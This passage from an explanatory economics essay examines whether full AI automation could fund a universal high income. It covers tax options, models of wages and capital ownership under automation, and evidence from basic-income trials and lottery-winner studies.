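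The government would also have to act while its tax revenue from wages was falling and its spending on the unemployed was rising, before anyone knew whether enough extra output was coming to make the cheques safe.

### Land, status and human company

Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy is known for its huge bitcoin holdings, has raised the objection behind Semafor's joke about penthouses. Land in a particular location, original paintings and places at the most selective university would also stay scarce. People may still want a human nurse or a live musician, and they may have to pay a great deal for one if nobody needs a wage.

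Housing shows how much this could matter. Suppose a household gets $64,000 a year and spends $20,000 on rent and the other $44,000 on things that machines can make. If the price of those things falls by three-quarters, the same purchases cost $11,000, and the household has $33,000 to spare. It could buy more machine-made goods and be richer. But if every household competes for the same homes with its spare money, rents could rise to as much as $53,000, at which point tenants would live just as they did before and landlords would collect the whole gain.

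Real life would fall somewhere between these two cases. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models the difference between them and concludes that the income from scarce assets rises only if automation frees up resources that people do not use up by buying more of the automated goods. Who benefits depends on who owns the scarce assets as well as who has the income. The rise in rents would hurt a tenant but not a family that owns its home, even if both received the same cheque.

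A reasonable reply to the housing example is that robots could build more and taller homes, so only the location is fixed, and people who do not need a job do not have to live near one. That might lower rents in expensive cities. It would do less for someone who wants to live on a particular beach, but a person can have a high income without living there.

Falling prices could also turn a small payment into a high income. For $12,000 to buy what $64,000 buys today, prices would have to fall by 81%. At 8% a year, the rate in the example above, that would take about 21 years. A government could then provide universal high income for the cost of a basic one, without issuing much money. This is the most plausible form of Musk's forecast, but housing prices would have to fall too, because $12,000 would not cover the present rent of the household above.

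### What is left to tax

If issuing $17.3 trillion a year is too inflationary, most of the money has to come from taxes or publicly owned assets. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), University of Virginia economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood examine what governments could tax as machines take over work. They divide the change into two stages. In the first, human labour loses its importance, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and absorb a growing share of it, for instance by building more machines.

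Taxes on wages are the first to fail. Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that a government can raise from them. If the tax rate is t, revenue from wages is t times the labour share times output. Raising t increases the first part but makes people work less, which reduces output. In their model, revenue is highest when

t = 1 / (1 + ε × labour share),

where ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. Revenue as a share of output is then the labour share divided by (1 + ε × labour share). Suppose ε is 0.5, so that a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces hours by about 5%. With a labour share of 60%, the government can collect at most 46% of GDP. That would not cover the $64,000 payment, which costs 54%, even if the government spent nothing on anything else. With a labour share of 30%, the ceiling falls to 26%, and with a labour share of 10% it is below 10%.

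These are shares of output, and output may be growing quickly. Korinek and Lockwood point out that taxes on wages could raise more dollars even as their share of output falls. Whether they do depends on what happens to wages as automation spreads.

In the first stage they recommend taxing consumption instead. A constant tax on spending works like a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth, because people pay it when they spend their money, wherever the money came from. For example, a shareholder who has never had a job pays it when buying a yacht. The tax also leaves the reward for saving unchanged, so it doesn't discourage investment in more machines. The rising sales tax that Diamandis and Schreiber proposed for universal high income is this kind of tax.

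Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States could replace all its current federal and local taxes with a consumption tax of 37.5%, which they get by dividing total tax revenue (25% of GDP) by consumption (about two-thirds of GDP). The same method gives a rate of 118% if the government also has to fund the $64,000 payment. Something that costs $10 before tax would then cost almost $22, so the payment would buy only as much as about $29,000 would at pre-tax prices. To provide the living standard it had promised, the government would have to make larger payments and set an even higher tax. If growth had already reduced the payment to 20% of GDP, the rate would be about 68%.

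In theory, a government could raise the consumption tax as high as it liked once nobody worked, because the tax could no longer discourage work. Korinek and Lockwood show that everyone's consumption would become nearly equal as the rate rose. In practice, people would evade the tax, trade on the black market or make things at home. When such problems limit the rate, the best policy in the model also includes some tax on the ordinary return to capital, even though that tax slows investment.

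A tax on the value of land does not reduce the amount of land, so the government can take much of the rent without making the economy less productive. The same applies to other assets in fixed supply, such as radio frequencies and unique sets of data. If automation raises rents sharply, as Saylor's objection implies, those rents will be very suitable to tax. Governments make little use of such taxes today, partly because pure rent is hard to measure and partly because landowners object.

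The second stage would require a tax on the AI systems' capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood treat this like a harvest, since whatever people take now can't help the stock grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. Raising $17.3 trillion at that rate would require AI capital worth about $430 trillion, more than 13 times present GDP.

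Some proposals would tax AI more directly by charging for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. *Position* (2026) urges researchers to work on token taxes to maintain revenue during the first stage. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone. When an AI agent takes over the job, that money becomes profit or capital gains, which governments tax much more lightly, so revenue would fall.

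The same paper sets out four objections by the commentator Dave Friedman. A token is an accounting unit with no fixed value. AI companies write the software that counts tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. The price per token has fallen by a factor of about 200 a year, so any fixed charge would soon be either far too high or too low to matter. And a tax on American providers would favour foreign ones. These are good arguments against a charge per token, but much weaker ones against a percentage of the price consumers pay, which is how Korinek and Lockwood would apply the tax. A percentage adjusts when prices fall, and a government can collect it on imported services too.

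### Could AI profits pay for a basic income?

Nayebi asks how productive AI would have to become before a government could fund a $12,000 basic income from the profits. His model assumes that machines can do 42% of the tasks in the economy and that no new kinds of work appear. Capability, written γ, is the productivity of AI on the automated tasks, with automation before AI set at 1.

The calculation has three steps:

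1. **Income from automated tasks.** Its share of GDP is (0.42γ)^1.52 × 3.5^−0.52, which is about 14% when γ is 1. The number 3.5 combines general productivity with the amount of capital per dollar of output. The exponents reflect how hard it is to substitute automated tasks for human ones.
2. **The government's part.** Operating AI and complying with regulations use up 60% of the income. The government takes 14.5% of the rest, the effective rate of federal corporate tax. It therefore receives 0.40 × 0.145, or 5.8%, of the income from automated tasks.
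3. **The threshold.** The basic income costs 11% of GDP. Setting 5.8% of the income from the first step equal to 11% of GDP gives γ = 5.6.

By this calculation, AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation. If the government captured a third of the profits instead of 14.5%, the threshold would fall to 3.2 times. Nayebi concludes that a moderate increase in the public's share can substitute for a large improvement in the technology, and that raising it further, up to nationalisation, would add less.

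The figure of 5.6 cannot be right, however, because AI income cannot exceed GDP. If the government receives 5.8% of AI income and needs 11% of GDP, AI income would have to be 190% of GDP. Even if AI earned all of GDP, the government would collect only 5.8% of it, or about $6,900 per adult at today's GDP. At the government's present share of AI income and with these costs, no improvement in AI would be enough. The threshold of 3.2 is at least possible, but it requires AI to earn 83% of GDP, leaving 17% for everyone who still works.

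This correction strengthens the argument that politics matters more than capability. A government that waits for better AI and leaves its share of the profits unchanged can never fund even a basic income this way. It also has revenue that the 14.5% leaves out, from taxes on dividends, capital gains and the owners' spending. Nayebi based the assumed costs on estimates of OpenAI's margins and calls them highly uncertain, so they may be too high. If costs fell below about 24% of AI income, the present tax rate could in principle be enough.

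Universal high income is unaffordable on the same assumptions. With costs at 60%, a government that nationalised every AI company in an economy run entirely by AI would have 40% of GDP to distribute, but the $64,000 payment would cost 54% of GDP at today's output. To fund it, either the companies' costs would have to fall or the economy would have to grow while the payment stayed fixed.

The amount of profit the government can tax also depends on competition. Companies earn larger profits when a few of them dominate the market. If many compete, customers get more of the gain through lower prices, which makes the basic income harder to fund from profits but also means people need less of it. According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, the owners of computing power will keep earning scarcity profits only while computing power limits how much AI can do.

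A government can also own assets and spend the returns. Norway invests its oil revenue in a public fund, and Singapore lets its government spend up to half of the expected long-run return on its reserves. Nayebi suggests a similar fund could hold shares in AI infrastructure, an idea that resembles the collective ownership Altman now favours.

Most countries would have less to tax or own than the United States. If a country mainly imports AI services, companies may record the profits elsewhere, even when the AI has replaced that country's workers. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that a world where machines could do all work would need a globally administered basic income. No institution has the power to collect taxes to fund such a program.

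## Economic models of who earns when machines do the work

Musk's phrase "resulting in" suggests that full automation would give everyone a high income by itself, without anyone having to design taxes or send cheques. Whether that is true depends first on wages. Economists have built several models that disagree about what happens to wages as machines take over, and a small example makes the disagreements easier to follow.

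### How wages can rise and then collapse

Suppose that making a table takes ten tasks, and that each takes an hour, whether a person or a suitable machine does it. All ten are necessary, so nine finished tasks are worth nothing without the tenth. Companies can hire as many machines as they want for the value of 0.02 tables an hour, and competition keeps their profits at zero. If machines do m of the tasks, their owners receive 0.02m tables and the workers divide the rest:

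hourly wage = (1 − 0.02m) / (10 − m)

| Tasks that machines do | Hourly wage, in tables |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

Automation makes workers better off at first. When machines do nine of the ten tasks in making a table, an hour of work completes a whole table instead of a tenth of one and pays about eight times as much.

The formula no longer applies once machines can do the tenth task. Ten hours of machine time can then make a table without human help, so each machine hour is worth 0.1 tables. An hour of human work replaces one machine hour, so it is worth the same. The wage falls by 88%, to its level before there were any machines. Falling prices don't offset this loss, because the example already measures the wage in tables.

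The machines' owners do much better. Extra machines used to be useless without a worker for the last task, but now ten extra hours of machine time make another table. Each hour costs 0.02 tables to provide and earns 0.1, so the owners have a strong reason to build more machines, and output can grow as fast as they build them.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, turned this idea into a model of a whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do everything below a threshold, which rises over time. The model uses these quantities:

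- Φ is the share of tasks below the threshold.
- K is the amount of capital, which here means machines, and L is the amount of labour.
- A is general productivity.
- σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set it below 1, so tasks depend heavily on each other, as they do in making a table.

As long as workers are scarce, output is

Y = A × [K^((σ−1)/σ) × Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) × (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

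Workers stop being scarce when Φ reaches K/(K + L), and from then on

Y = A × (K + L).

In the second equation one more worker adds exactly as much as one more unit of capital, so both earn the same.

In one of their cases, there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour and σ is 0.2. The wage rises to almost seven times its starting level by the time machines can do 83% of tasks. It then falls by about 85%, back to its starting level, by the time they can do 91%. So wages can collapse while 9% of tasks still need a person, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks until their labour is no longer scarce.

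That case holds the number of machines fixed. In reality people would build more, which makes workers scarce again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. In one version of the model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so some always remain. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages grow at twice the rate of automation as long as machines take over no more than 9% of the remaining tasks a year. Beyond that, faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18%, investment can't keep up and wages stop growing.

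They also simulated four timetables:

| Scenario | When machines can do every task | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Never | Grow by about 2% a year, roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | After 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | After 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Never, but machines take over many tasks quickly | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

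The 20-year and 5-year figures come from an estimate that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. The model shows what would follow from such a timetable, but it is not evidence that the timetable is right.

The business-as-usual scenario also doesn't guarantee that wages keep rising. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, and give it a tenth of national income, wages peak after about ten years. By year 25 workers are no longer scarce, even though some tasks will always need a person. The limited supply of minerals restricts how many machines are worth building, so investment falls behind automation.

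### Why total wages might not fall

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, argues in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that workers as a group would earn at least as much with AGI as without it, although their share of national income would shrink towards zero.

He measures everything in compute, meaning computing power. If Q is the economy's total compute and H is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, then once machines can do all the essential work, output in the simplest version of the model is

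Y = A × (Q + H).

Here A is the output that one unit of compute can produce. Workers receive A × H, so the labour share is H/(Q + H). If H and Q are both 100, workers get half of national income. If Q then grows to 9,900, they get 1%. Their pay is the same in both cases, but the economy is 50 times larger and the owners of the computers have received all the growth.

To show that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI, Restrepo imagines a group of workers who move to a zone without AI and produce things the old way. They would earn as much there as they did before. If they earned less outside the zone, moving there would increase the economy's output. But a competitive economy already arranges its workers to produce as much as possible, so wages outside must be at least as high.

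The argument is sound, but the guarantee is weaker than it seems. Restrepo's starting point is an economy with no compute at all, like the first row of the table, where the wage was 0.10. Workers today are further down that table because machines have already raised their wages, so a fall from 0.82 to 0.10 would be consistent with his result. The guarantee also covers only the sum of all wages, so some workers could lose a great deal while others gained.

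It also requires that compute and human skill be the only scarce inputs. People in a real zone without AI would need land and energy, and would have to outbid data centres for both. Restrepo replies that AI would help increase the supply of both, and that the sum of wages, rents and other income from scarce resources would still not fall. The higher rents in that sum would benefit workers who own land, but tenants would have to pay them.

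Wages during the transition also depend on whether computers or software limit the pace of automation. If AI learns new skills faster than companies can build computers, compute stays expensive. A company then replaces a worker only once compute is cheap enough to match the wage, and total wages rise throughout the transition. If computers are plentiful and software is the limit, companies can automate a task as soon as a breakthrough makes it possible. Workers can then lose income suddenly, as they do in Korinek and Suh's simulations, where the automation threshold rises on a fixed schedule.

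Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that the world's computers could together perform about 10^21 as of 2023, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. To match eight billion brains, computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold, which would take about 16 years if it doubled every year. This is a very rough guide to how far there is to go, because software can do some jobs with far less computing than a brain uses.

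### When layoffs shrink the market

In January, Burry objected that somebody has to buy what AI produces. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a related worry, that companies will automate so much that they damage their own market, even though each can see it happening.

In their example, seven companies compete. A task costs $100 if a worker does it and $30 if AI does, so automating it saves $70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay from a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. The company that laid off the worker bears only a seventh of that loss, or $5, and its rivals bear the rest. That company gains $65 by automating the task, while the seven companies together gain only $35.

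Each further task is harder to automate. In this example the extra cost rises by $1 for every 1% of tasks that AI already does, so each company stops at 65%. The owners as a group would do best at 35%. In general the excess is

ℓ × (1 − 1/N) / k,

where ℓ is the loss of sales per task, N is the number of companies and k is how quickly the extra cost rises. A monopoly would have no excess, because it would bear the whole loss itself. At 35%, automation adds about $6 to profits for every task the company performs, but at 65% it adds less than $2. Workers' total income falls by about 25% in the first case and 46% in the second.

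The seven companies cannot easily agree to automate less. Each makes more money by automating up to 65%, whatever the others do, so each has a reason to break an agreement.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write in their abstract that neither a universal basic income nor a tax on capital income can eliminate the excess, and that only a tax on automation can. The body of the paper supports narrower claims. The basic income in the model goes equally to people who keep their jobs and people who lose them. It adds the same amount to spending however many tasks a company automates, so the company still gains $65 from automating the next one. The payment would therefore not slow the layoffs, but it would support the people laid off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also caution against applying the result to every form of basic income.

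In the model, a capital income tax doesn't change how much a company automates, because the tax takes the same fraction of profit at every level of automation. A company that keeps 60% of its profit still earns the most at the level that maximizes profit before tax. But the model covers a single period and leaves out the decision to invest, which such a tax would probably affect most.

A charge of $30 for each automated task would work in the example, because it makes the company pay for the sales its rivals lose. But the word "only" is too strong, because by the paper's own equations the excess also disappears if displaced workers recover all their lost pay. Owners' spending would help much less. If they spent half their profits on the industry's products, each company would still automate about 61% of its tasks.

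In the trap's basic model, companies sell as many goods after the layoffs as before, but at lower prices. The layoffs therefore threaten profits and wages but not output, which limits the trap as an objection to Musk in the same way that it limits Burry's argument about spending.

Governments could also respond to a fall in spending. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, study a similar problem in an economy with a central bank. If the bank does nothing, the economy can slump because income shifts from workers to capital owners, who save more of it. If the bank cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom.

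In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the labour share equals the share of tasks that people still do. If that falls from 60% to 50%, total wages still rise as long as output grows by more than 20%. They expect workers to end up earning more after a few years of full employment, but the central bank might not be able to maintain full employment alone. Keeping everyone employed would at first require lower real wages, and since employers rarely cut pay in dollars, prices would have to rise. Later, interest rates might hit zero before the bank had cut them enough. Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or labour tax cuts to help with both problems. Musk predicts deflation, but in the first stage of their model prices rise while productivity grows quickly.

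### Who owns the machines

If wages stop growing with the economy, people's incomes depend on what they own. The economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who debated Burry in January, addressed this problem in a December 2025 essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Its title refers to Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which argued that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

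Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulated more capital, each piece of it earned less and the workers who used it earned more. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. Full automation would end this effect because machines would no longer need workers. The rich could keep accumulating machines without lowering the return on them or raising anyone's wages.

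Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. They suggest that the coefficient for incomes might reach 0.95 under full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest Gini coefficient on record for a country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

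Differences in saving and returns would then widen the gap. Suppose one family has ten times as much capital as another, and its fortune grows by 10% a year while the other's grows by 5%. After 50 years, the richer family has about 100 times as much. The poorer family has still become 11 times richer, so extreme inequality is compatible with a high income for everyone who owns something. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, so they have no capital that could grow to provide a high income.

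Owning a home may offer less protection than it seems to. Real estate makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to gain little value because they aren't used to build or run robots. Poor countries would have a similar problem. They have been catching up by combining their plentiful labour with imported machines, and this would stop working once machines could run without that labour.

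The essay drew several replies from economists. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income, but argues that the share would reach 100% only under extreme conditions. Capital would have to keep earning enough to make people invest more, however much of it there already was. Any lasting shortage, such as a shortage of land, would eventually prevent this. Rapid progress also makes machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, new machines must earn 33% a year indefinitely.

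That hurdle is high, but capital would clear it in Korinek and Suh's simulations, which assume that under full automation a machine earns 50% a year and loses 10% of its value. Raising the loss to 30% would cut long-run growth from 18% a year to 8%. Because the 50% is assumed, the simulations show only that obsolescence doesn't rule out endless accumulation. A fixed resource does stop accumulation in their model, but this doesn't help workers, because wages also fall to what a machine earns.

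Albrecht also thinks that perfect substitutes for people would make labour worthless, but that doesn't follow, because in both Korinek and Suh's model and Restrepo's, a worker whom a machine can replace perfectly still earns as much as the machine would cost to use. The labour share goes to zero because the number of machines keeps growing, even though each worker's pay stays above zero.

Knowing whether the labour share ends at 20% or at zero is little help in assessing Musk's forecast without also knowing how much the economy has grown. If the share fell from 60% to 20% while output grew fivefold, total wages would rise by two-thirds. If output only doubled, they would fall by a third.

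Albrecht's best objection is to the global, progressive tax on capital that Trammell and Patel call "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax and a government takes half of the return, investments must earn 10% before tax to be worth making. People would build fewer machines, and wages would fall as long as machines still make workers more productive. Trammell and Patel admit the tax would slow growth, but think limiting inequality is worth it.

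Albrecht also cites the economist Basil Halperin's point that governments could tax consumption or land instead. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agreed that a flat consumption tax, paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving under full automation, but objected that it would not prevent a few people from ending up with all the capital. That is a serious worry about power, but universal high income requires only that everyone have plenty to spend, which a consumption tax might still achieve.

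In an interview for Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell later discussed how to measure whether capital is becoming able to reproduce itself without human labour. A good measure would help settle the dispute with Albrecht, because the brake on accumulation fails only if capital can reproduce itself in this way.

### Work that stays valuable

All of this assumes that machines eventually do nearly everything. *Expertise*, a 2025 paper by David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT, examines what happens when machines do only part of a job. It treats a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which need more skill than others. If machines take over the easy tasks, the remaining job needs more expertise, so it pays better but fewer people qualify for it. If machines take over the hard tasks, more people can do the job and its pay falls.

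Autor and Thompson illustrate this with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both lost routine work to computers. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple tasks, and became better paid as their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost the more skilled part of their work, and became worse paid as their numbers grew. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across American occupations over four decades.

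Their framework applies directly to cheap expertise, the reported subject of Palihapitiya's essay. If AI does a lawyer's paperwork, the lawyer can spend more time on difficult cases and charge more. But if AI does the difficult cases, someone with much less training can handle the rest, and clients pay less. Cheap expertise is good for people who buy it and for newcomers to the profession, but bad for those whose income depended on its scarcity. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in 2026 that he had become more sceptical of the extreme scenarios for capital and labour, but more concerned about the rewards for traditionally valuable skills.

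Autor and Thompson's findings don't contradict the models of full automation, because expertise can protect a worker's pay only while some of the tasks still need a person. Thompson and two colleagues commended Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025, in *Discussion*).

People might still do some work even then. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and live entertainment, which doesn't have to expand for the economy to grow. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, but companies may leave some supplementary work to people because automating it isn't worth the compute. Pay for that work is limited by what it would cost to have a machine do it. If a machine could do a waiter's job for $40 an hour, waiters could not earn more than that for long.

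The ceiling depends on customers accepting the machine. Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, and gives the example of a sick child who could see a better AI doctor. Most parents would accept that doctor. But people who go to a concert to see a particular singer may not want a better machine at any price. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as the work of priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

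This is the most promising way for wages alone to provide a high income. If people always spent 20% of their income on things only other people could provide, the labour share could not fall below about 20%. If output then grew tenfold, total wages would more than triple, assuming a labour share of 60% today. Nobody knows whether people would spend that much on human company and performance, or how evenly the work would be spread.

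### What follows from abundance alone

In Korinek and Suh's model, a single representative household does all the work and owns all the machines, so it grows richer even as its wages collapse. In their case with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, full automation produces 11 units per person, of which 1 is wages and 10 is income from machines. Everyone receives 11 if ownership is equal, but if a tenth of the population owns all the machines, each owner receives 101 and everyone else receives 1. The technology and total output are the same in both cases, so full automation is not enough to give everyone a high income. Musk's forecast also needs an assumption about who owns the machines or shares in the income from them.

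The models cannot establish that premise, because they take tax rates and ownership as given and contain no voters or governments that might change them. They also can't be used to predict when any of this would happen, because the economist chooses the speed of automation as an input. Burry's forecast depends on how much time people have to adjust and whether workers whom employers no longer need would still have enough political leverage to demand a share, neither of which the models cover.

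## What experiments with cash payments and lottery wins show

Suppose a government found the money for universal high income. If the payments started while the economy still needed human workers, much would depend on how many of them kept working, because if many stopped, output would fall just as everyone had more to spend. If machines could already do all the work, the lost output wouldn't matter, but people would have to live without jobs. Trials that gave people money and studies of lottery winners provide some evidence on both problems.

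### A thousand dollars a month

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports how an American trial that paid people $1,000 a month affected their working lives. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, designed the trial. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar trial paid for by a German charity, Mein Grundeinkommen ("my basic income"). Both trials assigned the payments at random, so any large later difference between the recipients and the comparison group was probably due to the money.

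| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1,000 a month for three years | €1,200 a month for three years |
| Recipients | 1,000 | 107 |
| Comparison group | 2,000 people on $50 a month | 1,580 people without the payment |
| Who took part | Aged 21 to 40, on low household incomes | Aged 21 to 40, living alone, on below-average incomes |
| Rise in household income | About 40% | 46% to 110% |
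| Effect on having or seeking work | Down 4.1 percentage points | No change in employment, give or take 5 points |
| Effect on weekly hours | Down by 1 to 2 | Down by about 1.3 |

The American figures come from a January 2026 revision. Excluding the payments, recipients' own income fell about $1,800 a year behind the comparison group's, and the gap grew during the trial. Recipients and their partners cut their working hours by about the same amount. Households earned about 28 cents less for every dollar of payments.

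Vivalt and colleagues looked hard but found little evidence that recipients used the security to train, start a business or hold out for a better job, as supporters of basic income often hope. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They showed more interest in starting a business but were no more likely to start one. Those without work stayed out of work 0.8 months longer than the usual 7.8, and the jobs they eventually took were no better. Recipients spent nearly all the money, mostly on everyday goods and services. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) reports that parents spent some of it on their children and said they supervised them more closely.

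The German trial's results are closer to the American ones than its reputation for showing the opposite suggests. Recipients in both trials cut their hours by about the same amount, and with only 107 German recipients, the margin of error on employment is wide enough to include the American fall of 4.1 points. Neither trial found anything like a mass withdrawal from work. The German trial's co-leader, Susann Fiedler, says in WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026) that the data do not support the idea that financially secure people stop working, and that both the public and academic experts had expected a much larger effect.

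The American and German results differ on well-being. The American recipients felt better in the first year but after that no better than the comparison group. *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income?*, by The Editors, quotes the trial's health paper, which found no improvement in physical health and gains in mental health that had gone by the second year. In Germany, *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations, with smaller gains in mental health and sense of purpose. A rise of that size would move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to above about two-thirds of it. On average, 91% of the combined improvement remained 6 and 18 months after the payments stopped.

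Bohmann and colleagues suggest that control over the money explains the difference. The Germans lived alone when the trial began and could each decide how to use €1,200, while the American payment went to households averaging three people. The German recipients saved about a third of the money, gave some away, slept longer and saw more of their friends. This explanation is plausible, but the countries also differ in health insurance and welfare benefits, and the Americans were poorer to begin with. If the explanation is right, Musk's cheques would do more good if paid to each adult rather than to each household.

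Dozens of smaller American pilots have produced more positive employment results. The American Enterprise Institute's *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots in the United States?* (2026) counted 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised trials that published employment results, the share of people with a job rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from Economic Security Project, which campaigns for such payments, concludes that cash strengthens employment, partly because full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes it examined. Some of those programmes had no randomised comparison group, and many people would have found work anyway as the economy recovered from the pandemic. The OpenResearch result deserves more weight than a typical pilot's because the trial was larger, lasted longer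 and had employers' records to check against what people said.

### An older set of trials

American and Canadian governments tested a different design, the negative income tax, in the late 1960s and the 1970s. A family with no earnings receives a guaranteed amount, and the government reduces the payment as the family earns more. If the guarantee is $12,000 and the reduction is 50 cents per dollar earned, a family that earns $10,000 receives $7,000, and the payment ends once earnings reach $24,000.

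For decades economists believed that these trials had reduced work only a little and that one of them had broken up marriages. *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments* (Dolan, 2026) describes how Chris Riddell and W. Craig Riddell re-examined the data on two-parent families. They found undigitised paper records in a Winnipeg archive and used them to enlarge the Canadian sample by 65%, to 821 couples. In New Jersey, the original analysts had excluded about half of the 1,357 families, including all the couples who separated.

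In *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, Riddell and Riddell restore the missing families to the data and estimate much larger falls in work than the old consensus did. Their estimates are similar for New Jersey, Denver and Manitoba, but they found problems with the random assignment in Gary and Seattle. They also found that marriages were happier and that divorce did not surge.

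These old trials may be a better guide to a national scheme than the recent ones. The OpenResearch participants kept the full $1,000 however much they earned, and nobody raised their taxes to pay for it. A family on a negative income tax gets money but keeps less of each dollar it earns, as would most workers under a tax-funded universal payment. The 118% consumption tax needed for the $64,000 payment, for example, would cut what an hour's wage can buy by more than half.

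### Lottery winners

The American trial paid about as much as the $12,000 basic income costed earlier. A universal high income of $64,000 would be more than five times as large, and nobody has run a trial at that level. The closest substitute is evidence from lottery winners.

In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues followed about 200,000 Swedish lottery players who were of working age when they won or entered the draw. They compared players who had the same chance of a large prize, because comparing winners with people who never gamble would be misleading. In one lottery, for example, scratch-card winners went on a morning television show and drew a second ticket that set the size of their prize.

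The winners' earnings fell immediately and stayed lower for more than ten years. Their annual earnings before tax fell by about 1.1% of the prize, so someone who won a million kronor (about $140,000) earned about 11,000 kronor less a year, or 5.5% of average earnings in the sample. Most of the drop came from working fewer hours, and winners were no more likely to change employer or occupation.

Americans react more strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) uses tax records to compare state lottery winners with people who won later. The main sample has 90,731 winners of at least $30,000. For each extra dollar a year that the prize provided, households earned about 50 cents less. They also paid about 10 cents less in tax on their earnings, so they could spend 60 cents more. High earners reduced their earnings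 more than low earners did.

The Swedish result has to be converted to a yearly figure before both results can be applied to a payment of $64,000 a year. The winners were 44 on average. An American of that age who expects to live to 80 would need a prize of about $1.57 million to draw $64,000 every year at 2.5% interest.

- **Sweden:** 1.1% of $1.57 million is about $17,000, so a median full-time worker would earn 27% less.
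- **United States:** 50 cents for each of 64,000 dollars is $32,000, so the same worker would earn 50% less.

If the fall in earnings came entirely from shorter hours, a 40-hour week would shrink to about 29 hours on the Swedish estimate and 20 on the American one. Work would be optional, as Musk predicts, and many people would still choose to do some. But payments to every adult, totalling $17.3 trillion, would reduce earnings by $4.7 trillion to $8.7 trillion, or about 15% to 27% of GDP. The actual loss would be smaller because pensioners earn little. Even half the estimated loss would be a deep recession, and if the payments began before robots could make up for the lost work, prices would rise faster than calculated earlier.

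This is a rough extrapolation, and the American half is especially weak because the average prize in that study was worth about $8,000 a year after tax, and the median only $1,900. An extra dollar may matter less to someone already receiving $50,000 a year, or it may be enough to let them quit. Linear arithmetic also fails for low earners, since someone who makes $25,000 cannot earn $32,000 less.

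The Swedish data cover larger payments. One lottery paid winners 10,000 to 50,000 kronor a month for 10 to 50 years. The largest instalments came to about $84,000 a year after tax, which is on the scale of a universal high income. Cesarini and colleagues found little evidence that the effect per krona varied with the size of the prize, so the Swedish figure of 27% does not rely on extrapolating from small prizes. Applying it to the United States, however, assumes that Americans would respond as Swedes did. Golosov and colleagues compared the two countries using the same measures, still found a clear difference, and warned against using one country's estimate in another.

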